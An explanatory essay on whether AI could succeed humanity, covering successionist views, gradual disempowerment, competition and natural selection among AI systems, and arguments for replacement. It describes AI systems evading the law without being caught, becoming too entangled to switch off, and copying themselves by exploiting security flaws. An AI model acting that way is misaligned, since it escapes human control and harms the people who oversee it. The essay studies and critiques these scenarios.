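# AI as a successor civilisation to humanity, and whether human goals are a form of collective optimisation

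## What it means to call AI a successor civilisation

A successor civilisation is a civilisation of artificial minds that takes over from humanity as the main influence on the future. Today, human decisions and carelessness determine more of what happens on Earth than the actions of any other species, but some AI researchers, philosophers and investors expect machines to take over that role. This process is called succession, whether or not humans survive it. Successionism is the view that succession by AI would be good or that people should bring it about.

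A successor can simply come afterwards, as mammals did after the dinosaurs, or it can also inherit something it has some right to, as a daughter does when she takes over her father's firm. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes successionists as people for whom AI is "our rightful heir", which is succession in the second sense. AI would then have to inherit from humanity as a single entity that persists while its members come and go, and much of the dispute is about whether humanity is such an entity.

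### A short history

The idea that machines could succeed humanity is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, and concluded that people were "creating our own successors". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a transition from biological to postbiological intelligence and described the resulting machines as humanity's offspring. Marvin Minsky adopted that image in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering that they would, "but they will be our children". Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it.

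In the 2010s, people who could act on the argument began to debate it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species, because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Musk cites this exchange as his reason for starting OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Richard Sutton, a winner of computer science's Turing Award, comparing AIs to children whom no parent would want to be able to switch off.

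By September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, had organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. In his talk he likened humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier. Samuel attended for Vox on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Some guests wanted to upgrade the human species, others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether, and not everyone accepted the label "successionist". Samuel judges successionism highly influential. Her guest list shows that people at leading laboratories are interested in the view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

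Musk's position, or at least his tone, has changed. In August 2014 he publicly hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, but added that it looked increasingly probable that they were. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres reproduces the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), along with the alarmed reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines.

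The post leaves open what becomes of the humans. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk allowed that people may be only a starting program for machine intelligence but put himself on "team human", according to a Chinese digest of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), his reason is that civilisation needs humans as a safety net, since they have proved themselves on Earth and nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. That reason would no longer apply if the machines proved reliable.

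### Five outcomes

"AI will take over" can mean at least four futures, which people usually contrast with a fifth in which AI remains a tool. In that fifth future, machines do a growing share of the work while people still decide its purpose. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, argued for it at the symposium, where Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. Powerful tools require alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. But alignment alone does not keep AI a tool, because an aligned system will govern a country if its makers intend it to.

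Merger means that people gradually turn themselves into machines. Minsky described replacing failing organs, attaching devices to the brain, and finally copying the brain part by part, reproducing just enough of what each part does for the others to keep working. He saw no sense in separating "us" from "them" here, so he didn't consider it replacement. Whether he was right depends on whether someone remains the same person throughout the process. Minsky granted that someone who exchanged one brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up an identity, which is why he proposed to copy them. It also depends on who can make the transition. A biologist at the symposium was keen on merger and expected only a select group of people to make it. For everyone else, merger would be hard to distinguish from replacement.

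A handover is a deliberate transfer of control over society to AI, with humans still alive. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had already found such talk common in San Francisco, but she had lived there for only three weeks, so her essay is a newcomer's impression rather than a survey. The man's resignation makes it hard to call such a handover deliberate, because if nobody believes there is an alternative, it is unclear who is choosing. Whether anyone could consent to the transfer on humanity's behalf is a separate dispute.

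Replacement with extinction leaves an AI civilisation and no humans. This could happen without malice, if machines took over the land and energy people live on or if people stopped having children. At the symposium's after-party, a researcher from a major AI company said he could accept this outcome because AIs have learned from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on in them.

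AI could replace humanity through slow decline, without a decision or a catastrophe. This process is also called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Butler sketched an early version in his letter in The Press. He predicted that more people would spend their lives tending machines each year, until humans stood to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He supposed that the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. That reason for kindness would last only as long as the dependence, and Butler admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help.

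He also proposed a test of how far the decline had gone. If someone objects that destroying the machines is now impossible, then "the mischief is already done". The test is crude, since a society might be unable to do without its machines and still be able to direct them, as most rich countries are with electricity. But it helps explain why slow decline is hard to see. In its early years, the decline looks just like people using AI as a tool, and the difference is whether they could still take decisions back if they wanted to.

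### Torres's objection to the word

The vocabulary of succession is hardest to apply to a merger of humans and machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists who write only about successionists overlook a larger group. Successionists, as Torres describes them, would build wholly new machines that displace people like an invasive species let loose on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but still want humanity to be replaced by posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond any present human's, who would be transformed versions of themselves. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to quarrel in public over which kind of replacement is best. Torres belonged to this milieu from 2009 to 2019, according to Torres (2026), *The Media Is Failing Us*.

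The label "successionist" leaves some people out. Torres says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not appear to be a successionist. Yet Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain. Anyone worried about the end of *Homo sapiens* has reason to ask about Altman's plan as well as Faggella's.

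The charge that such people want extinction is harder to support. Torres separates a coexistence view, on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay, from a replacement view, on which ordinary humans disappear. Torres then argues that coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because ordinary humans would be of no use to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other purposes. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone who hopes for posthumans but doubts the prediction does not necessarily want ordinary humans to disappear. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example, but the quoted passages concern longer lives and digital minds that might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.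 The evidence supports the claims that the wish to become posthuman is widespread among technologists and that few of them have explained what would protect the people who decline.

### Three claims to keep apart

Torres conflates what people want with what would follow if they got it, and writers on every side of this subject make similar mistakes. Most of the confusion comes from failing to separate the forecast that succession will happen from the claims that it would be good and that it would fulfil humanity's purpose. Any one of these three could be true even if the other two were false.

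Whether AI will succeed humanity is a question of engineering, economics and politics, including whether rival firms and states could agree to stop. Predicting that it will happen does not imply that it would be good. In his letter, Butler said no philosophic mind could doubt that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. He described them as free of greed, jealousy and guilt, and superior to humans even in self-control, yet he ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. However much of this was satire, a person can consistently believe that a better-behaved successor is coming and still side with humanity.

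Assessing the claim about value requires knowing whom succession would be good for and which other outcomes it is being compared with. Much of the answer depends on whether AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient and a car is not, since a vandal who smashes a car wrongs only its owner. If AI systems have no interests of their own, a galaxy full of them might contain nobody for whom things go well, and a case for succession that rests on machine happiness fails. According to a post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, which Torres reproduces, Musk has recently suggested that AI models are moral patients. Even if they are, a successionist still has to show why beings whose interests count should also rule, since people owe cattle decent treatment but not political power.

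The claim about purpose is the strangest of the three, but it strongly attracts people who make the other two. Minsky ended his essay by saying that humans owe their minds to every creature that lived and died during evolution, and that their job is to keep all that work from going to waste. Musk's phrase "success condition" also implies a purpose, since only something with a function can succeed at it. Two terms from the theory of decision-making help show what such claims require.

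An optimiser is a system that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points. A thermostat set to twenty degrees is a small optimiser, because it brings a room near that temperature whether the room starts at ten degrees or thirty. A chess program is a larger one, because it steers towards checkmate from a vast number of positions. A system can be an optimiser without wanting anything. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 30, 20 and 10 if only the order matters.

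The claim about purpose could mean either of two things, and one could be true without the other. The first is that history has been moving towards machine intelligence all along, as a thermostat moves a room towards twenty degrees. That could be true without giving anyone a reason to help, since a process can tend towards an outcome that everyone caught up in it would hate. The second is that humanity itself prefers to have AI successors. That requires a preference belonging to humanity as a whole, something like a single ranking of futures, and it is not obvious where to find one. If half of all people prefer continued human rule to an AI civilisation and the other half prefer the reverse, their individual rankings do not yet give humanity a shared one.

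The claim that superintelligence is humanity's purpose is also in tension with the forecast that nobody can stop the race to build it. People who make the forecast usually mean that humanity cannot act as one, because each firm and state does what suits it and the combined result is perhaps one that none of them chose. Yet often the same people say that superintelligence is humanity's purpose, or that humanity might agree to hand over control, which treats humanity as something that can have aims and make decisions. These views do not strictly contradict each other, since an addict has aims and fails to act on them. But an addict's aims and failures occur in a single brain, and anyone who relies on the comparison has to explain what plays the role of that brain for eight billion people.

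## How competition could move power from people to machines

The forecast that machines will succeed humanity does not require them to rebel, or people to give their consent. It requires only that firms, armies and states compete, and that those that rely more on AI tend to beat those that rely on it less. Richard Sutton gave a very short version in September 2025, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published with a transcript. Sutton argued in four steps:

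1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. Patel agreed with all four steps of his argument.

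### Do the four steps hold?

Step one is true as a description, and most of the argument rests on it, since a humanity that could decide as one could also decide to stop building AI. But stopping would require much less than a unified point of view, only agreement on a single prohibition among the states and firms able to break it. Governments that agree on little else have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That was fairly easy because industry had substitutes and no state expected to dominate its rivals by cheating. A state that kept building AI while others stopped might expect to dominate them. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the temptation to cheat would break any agreement, which Sutton did not defend in the interview.

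Step two is stronger than the argument needs, because engineers can build powerful systems without understanding them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes how this happened. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of text, and Hendrycks notes that their developers discovered some of their abilities only after releasing them. Succession could therefore happen even if step two is false. Sutton would then have less reason for optimism, since he welcomes designed minds partly because he expects people to understand how they work.

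Step three looks more plausible every year. AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, began beating typical human players after two hours of practice against itself. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its codebase. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) cites this figure as a sign that AI may soon design its own successors. The remaining doubt is whether people will choose to stop, which leads back to step one.

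Step four has some support as a rule about species. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet they survive only where people let them. Within a society the rule is much weaker. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided where to drop it. Sutton himself remarked later in the interview that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. This kind of power comes with offices, property and weapons, and a highly intelligent system that holds none of them is not powerful. Step four therefore needs some account of how machines would come to hold them.

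In Estep's account, AI could gain power without wanting anything. He argues that today's language models have no final goal of their own and serve the passing goals of millions of users. But the companies that run them protect them from attack, improve them, and gather money, chips and energy for them, all things theorists had long predicted a power-seeking AI would do for itself. The companies do this for their own reasons, and they hand AI more decisions as it improves. The account explains why people will devote enormous resources to AI, but it is incomplete, since a racehorse also receives expensive care and owns nothing. AI would gain power only if its owners became unable or unwilling to take those resources back.

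### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that competition would also change the machines themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI systems appear to meet all three conditions. Many different systems are on the market, engineers build new versions from old ones or imitate a rival's, and customers abandon the ones that do worse.

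Hendrycks worries about which traits competition would spread. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, if an operator can easily switch off one system, but another is so entangled in the firm's daily work that nobody dares switch it off, the second will last longer, even if nobody designed it to resist shutdown. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Because AI could go through many generations in one human lifetime, he expects selection to eventually shape AI systems more than the original designers' wishes do.

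The three conditions alone do not show that AI will become selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2024 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, so selection can just as well produce the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's prediction depends on selection being blind, as it is in the wild, whereas people decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue. Boudry and Friederich still think AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality, as some people breed fighting dogs. They also share Hendrycks's fear of AI that "goes feral" and copies itself without supervision.

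Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how near that danger is. In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research). Boudry objected that they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, exploiting security flaws in other computers to do so, but granted that this was not yet evolution. Estep has a similar doubt about Hendrycks's argument, because AI still seems to lack much of what drives selection in nature, such as large populations of variants and a regular supply of new ones. Even so, human control over AI reproduction is less certain than it looked in 2024, because AI systems can copy themselves unasked.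 In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that human control over breeding would be enough. A breeder can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. Breeders also compete with each other. A breeder of gentle spaniels loses few customers to a breeder of guard dogs, but an army whose cautious AI reacts more slowly than the enemy's may lose the war. Boudry and Friederich answer that even ruthless competition need not favour dangerous traits, and they compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation. The comparison is reassuring when failures hurt the customer, since passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, but less so when the buyer profits and strangers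 bear the harm, as with an AI agent that breaks the law without getting caught.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could gradually lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It says the larger reason is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens when it ends.

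In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, which they have mainly because employers need their work. If AI does the same work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on human oversight of every decision fall behind firms that don't. Students and employers also stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes human workers even less competitive.

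People will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots. If these teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, power could start moving to machines while people still have their jobs. How fast the jobs then disappear depends partly on how firms organise themselves. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which, under some conditions, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. Under other conditions, an industry is already split between all-human and all-machine firms, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human firms all at once.

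Culture has depended on people in a different way, because customs, stories and beliefs have needed human minds to survive. A belief that destroyed everyone who held it would disappear with them. This limited murderous ideologies but did not prevent them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, a belief can keep spreading however badly it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot discovered an emotionally volatile persona called Sydney, and their posts and the resulting news stories entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company.

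Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even dictators have therefore had a reason to keep some of their subjects content, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could generate the revenue and replace the officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in that position to those that live on oil money, which need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. Norway is an exception, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their experience does not show what would happen if the state needed none of that.

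Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from a hostile economy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody needs to starve, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win policies that make them richer still. When the economy, the state or culture stops depending on people, it becomes harder to use the other two to protect them.

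Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe contains only feedback that makes things worse, and no organised opposition strong enough to change its course. Mass unemployment would presumably produce angry voters, strikes and politicians eager to lead them, perhaps long before AI could run a police force. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, but Jedlička is right that a society fighting over AI would not follow such a smooth path. He expects reversals, sudden breaks and countries that go separate ways. The result might be no safer, since a country that restricted AI could still find itself at the mercy of one that had not.

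### How quickly a share can shift

A simple model shows how a steady advantage in growth turns into dominance. Let A be the capital that AI systems control and H the capital that people control, where capital means everything productive except labour, such as factories, computers and land. If A grows at rate a and H grows at rate h, the ratio A/H grows at rate a − h. Writing s for AI's share of all capital, that ratio equals s/(1 − s), which is the odds form of the share: a share of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, therefore rises in a straight line:

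ln[s/(1 − s)] after t years = ln[s₀/(1 − s₀)] + (a − h) × t

Here s₀ is AI's starting share. The log-odds are about −4.6 at a share of 1 per cent and 0 at one half, so if AI starts at 1 per cent, the number of years it needs to reach half is 4.6 divided by its annual lead in growth. That is about 46 years if the lead is 10 percentage points a year, and about 9 years if it is 50.

| AI's lead in yearly growth | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
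|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 50 points | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The process looks harmless in its early years because, even with a 10-point lead, AI controls less than a tenth of all capital after two decades. The same process continues unchanged after that.

People can grow richer even as their share of the economy falls. If human capital grows by 5 per cent a year and AI's by 15 per cent, people will own about ten times as much after 46 years, when AI's share of total capital reaches half. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through goods in fixed supply, such as land. Total capital grows about twentyfold over the same 46 years. If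 the price of land rises as much, people who are ten times richer can afford only half as much land. Whether this harms them depends on how much land they need, but continued growth could eventually price them out of farmland.

The model also treats the lead in growth as fixed, but in the past such leads have usually shrunk. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls and wages rise, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that advanced AI could stop returns from falling, because robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are. The winners in their essay are still human, however. Once machines do all the work, nearly everything eventually goes to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save most and earn the highest returns. About 42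 per cent of Americans own no shares, so many families would start with little that could grow.

That exposes a gap in the share model, because AI systems today own nothing and the model does not explain how they would acquire the 1 per cent. A law against AI owning property would formally keep A at zero. But if owners let AI make every investment decision and could no longer follow its reasons, control would pass to AI even though people kept legal ownership.

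Taxes also change these growth rates. If AI's capital earns 15 per cent a year and its controllers reinvest everything, a tax of two thirds on those earnings cuts its growth to 5 per cent. In the example above, its lead then disappears and its share stops rising. Trammell and Patel think that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could keep inequality among people from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this claim from their prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and someone could accept the prediction but prefer another remedy. The model shows how long people have to change the growth rates, but it cannot show that succession is inevitable, because the rates are partly political choices.

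### Is the outcome already fixed?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whose company Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, deny that people have much choice. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will develop, and roughly in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, and reject the comparison with a ship's captain who picks a destination.

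Their evidence is that inventions seem to come when conditions allow them, whoever is working on them. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations converge as well. When Cortés reached the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, they had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

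These cases show that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but not that a joint refusal would fail, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. As evidence that joint refusals fail, Barnett and colleagues cite several unsuccessful attempts to hold a technology back, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. They set aside the limits on nuclear power because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning does look like a success for restraint, but Barnett and colleagues reply that it would take decades to bring any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

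Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, however. Most countries that could build them have not, the total number has fallen a long way since the Cold War, and no one has used them in war since 1945. The answer about cloning also allows for a delay of one generation, which would give people a great deal of time to prepare for AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and claim only that people seem unable to give it up entirely. Succession depends on how AI is used, and people could invent AI capable of every job and still decide what machines may own, which offices they may hold and who commands the army.

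In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first. This is compatible with much of the evidence from simultaneous discovery. Even if reliable ways of controlling AI and systems that can replace a whole workforce will both be invented, it matters a great deal which comes first.

Another reply is that the comparison with a stream assumes humanity's present lack of coordination is permanent. People have built institutions that let millions of strangers act together, and they could build better ones, perhaps with AI that helps them foresee consequences or check whether others are keeping an agreement. Hendrycks himself grants that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection among AIs. But it may come too late, because international institutions usually take decades to mature,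 while in the share model a 50-point lead takes AI from 1 per cent of capital to half in nine years. A first agreement would not need to include all of humanity, though. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced systems, so those two governments could achieve much of the coordination needed if each could verify what the other was doing.

Belief in the forecast makes such an agreement harder to reach. Jedlička cites the old example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a laboratory certain that its rivals will build superintelligence has a reason to build it first, and its rivals can reason the same way. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to join them and help "accelerate the inevitable". If the outcome depends on enough people accepting such invitations,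 it is not inevitable and resembles a bank run, which governments have learned to stop by guaranteeing deposits.

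## The argument that AI successors could be worth more than humans

Some philosophers and technologists think that artificial minds could have such good lives, or so much moral value, that the future would be better if they replaced us. They judge this impartially, giving no extra weight to their own family, country or species. If they are right, perhaps people shouldn't stop succession even if they could. Many people reject the impartial standpoint because they are attached to humanity in particular, but the argument also has problems for those who accept it.

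### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), concludes that people should bring about their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. His argument has five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
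2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if they sustained artificial beings instead of humans.
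5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people alive now would be low.

Shiller says only that for humanity to replace itself would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He rules out force and suicide, leaves everyone free to have children, and does not say whether people have a duty to replace themselves.

Most of Shiller's defence concerns step three. Suppose a government lets companies burn far more coal. Over a century this changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live on the hotter planet would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong, and Shiller infers that it matters how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He then argues that there is no principled line between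 making the future worse and failing to make it better. A choice that determines who will exist brings about a better-off or worse-off group without raising or lowering anyone's well-being. He adds that if harms to the future counted but benefits did not, people could hardly ever justify a large policy, since nearly all large policies cause both.

This is a good argument for caring about the welfare of our successors, but steps two and five are weaker. Shiller imagines engineers choosing a mind's traits one by one, but today's language models pick up their traits from human writing, so leaving out human vices may not be easy. Whether such systems would keep human virtues is a separate dispute.

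Step five depends on people not minding much if their species ended. Danaher offers some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that creating artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. But many people want human children, and Shiller would not stop them. If 99 per cent of eight billion people chose artificial offspring, the other 80 million could repopulate the planet within a few centuries. Extinction without force would therefore require nearly unanimous agreement for generations, which would be unprecedented.

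Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfections make life richer. He replies that designers can give artificial beings the right amount of imperfection, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that doctors would have to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that the perfected humans would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that people could keep a few small human communities going. This last reply gives up human extinction, the most shocking part of the thesis, but leaves the rest almost intact.

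Shiller accepts that some readers will find the conclusion absurd and infer that at least one of the argument's assumptions is false. He makes this response easier by saying in a footnote that it is about equally plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. Sceptics can deny that anyone could create such minds or know they had done so, deny that anything could replace human value, or deny that we owe future generations much. Shiller finds doubt about machine minds very reasonable, especially doubt that we could ever know we had created them. But he warns that this doubt doesn't settle the moral question, so a sceptic who relies on it might have to accept replacement after a discovery in neuroscience.

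### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the 2025 symposium on the subject, has written that a successor must exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value", according to the journalists Sutner and Ajao. Vox reported that at the symposium he also stressed consciousness and suggested that AI might generate experiences and forms of value that humans cannot imagine.

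Faggella starts from the claim that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Life started as chemicals and has produced humans, whose experience is far richer than anything that came before. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he tells Koetsier that he presumes there is as much room for improvement above humans as there was below them. Minds beyond ours could also spread value through the galaxy, where biological humans may never go. He concludes that the rise of such minds, which he calls ascension, would be "the great moral good".

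He thinks only some AIs would be worthy successors. Unlike effective accelerationists, who want to build powerful AI as fast as possible, he thinks a reckless race could produce an unworthy one, and he favours international coordination to prevent such a race. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction while remaining open to replacement. Yet he also told Sutner and Ajao's podcast that people probably won't have much control over how they fade out, and that they might at best arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right about that, people can hope for a successor with the traits he lists but probably can't ensure it.

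The weak point of Faggella's definition is the word "subsequently", because it suggests that moral value follows from capability. The two may have increased together during evolution, but a machine can have one without the other. A chess program can beat every human player, yet it presumably feels no enjoyment. Survival is no better a guide to moral value, since bacteria have outlasted nearly everything else and will probably outlast us. If his successor has great moral value, it will be because of its experiences. Its other traits will determine only how many experiences there are and how long they continue. Extrapolating from evolution is also risky, because human experience became richer in one lineage of animals with nervous systems, and a machine built differently might be vastly more intelligent without continuing that trend.

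### What the charge of speciesism shows

Larry Page's accusation against Musk has a serious argument behind it. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that a given amount of pain is equally bad whether a human or a pig feels it. By the same reasoning, if an artificial mind could suffer exactly as a person does, its suffering would not matter less just because it runs on silicon.

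Some people hold the view that this argument attacks. Faggella tells Koetsier that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives no weight to posthuman experiences, however rich, because the beings who have them are not human, though Yampolskiy might describe his view differently. Other opponents of succession do not rely on this view. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, and opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind.

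But the charge of speciesism does not show that anyone may replace humans. Someone who gives up racism comes to believe that a child in another country matters as much as the child next door. That does not mean she may get rid of the child next door to make room for the other one. That would follow only if individuals mattered solely for the welfare they have, so that nothing is lost when one replaces another with equal welfare. This belief is much more controversial than the rejection of speciesism, and equal concern for all minds does not imply it.

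The charge can also apply to successionists. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) says that standing in the way of smarter and more capable beings could seem selfish, but maintains that humans should not abdicate their responsibilities. If superior intelligence entitled a being to take someone's place, clever people would be entitled to take everyone else's. Hardly anyone believes that, and an impartial observer would need a reason to treat machines differently.

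### Ten billion people or a trillion minds

Population ethics is the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose one option is 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and another is a trillion artificial minds with a welfare of 1 each. Zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so a mind at 1 has a life barely worth living. A third option is to create the minds and keep the people too.

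| View | Only the people | Only the minds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 500 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,500 billion |
| Average welfare | 50 | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Effect on existing people | none | loss, if it ends or worsens their lives | none, if the minds take nothing from them |

Replacing the people with the minds doubles the value of the world on the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, but cuts it by 98 per cent on the average view.

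On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who already exists or will exist anyway. The trillion minds would then have no claim to be created, because nobody would be deprived if they never existed. Sigal Samuel takes a similar position in Vox when she asks who a more valuable species would be valuable to. A successionist can answer that it would be valuable to the minds themselves once they existed. That is true, but it gives us a reason to create them only if possible beings have a claim on us.

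A drawback of the person-affecting view is that it also implies that the coal policy described earlier does not wrong the people who grow up on the hotter planet. The view does not always protect humanity either, since it would allow extinction if everyone alive happened to prefer a comfortable life without descendants.

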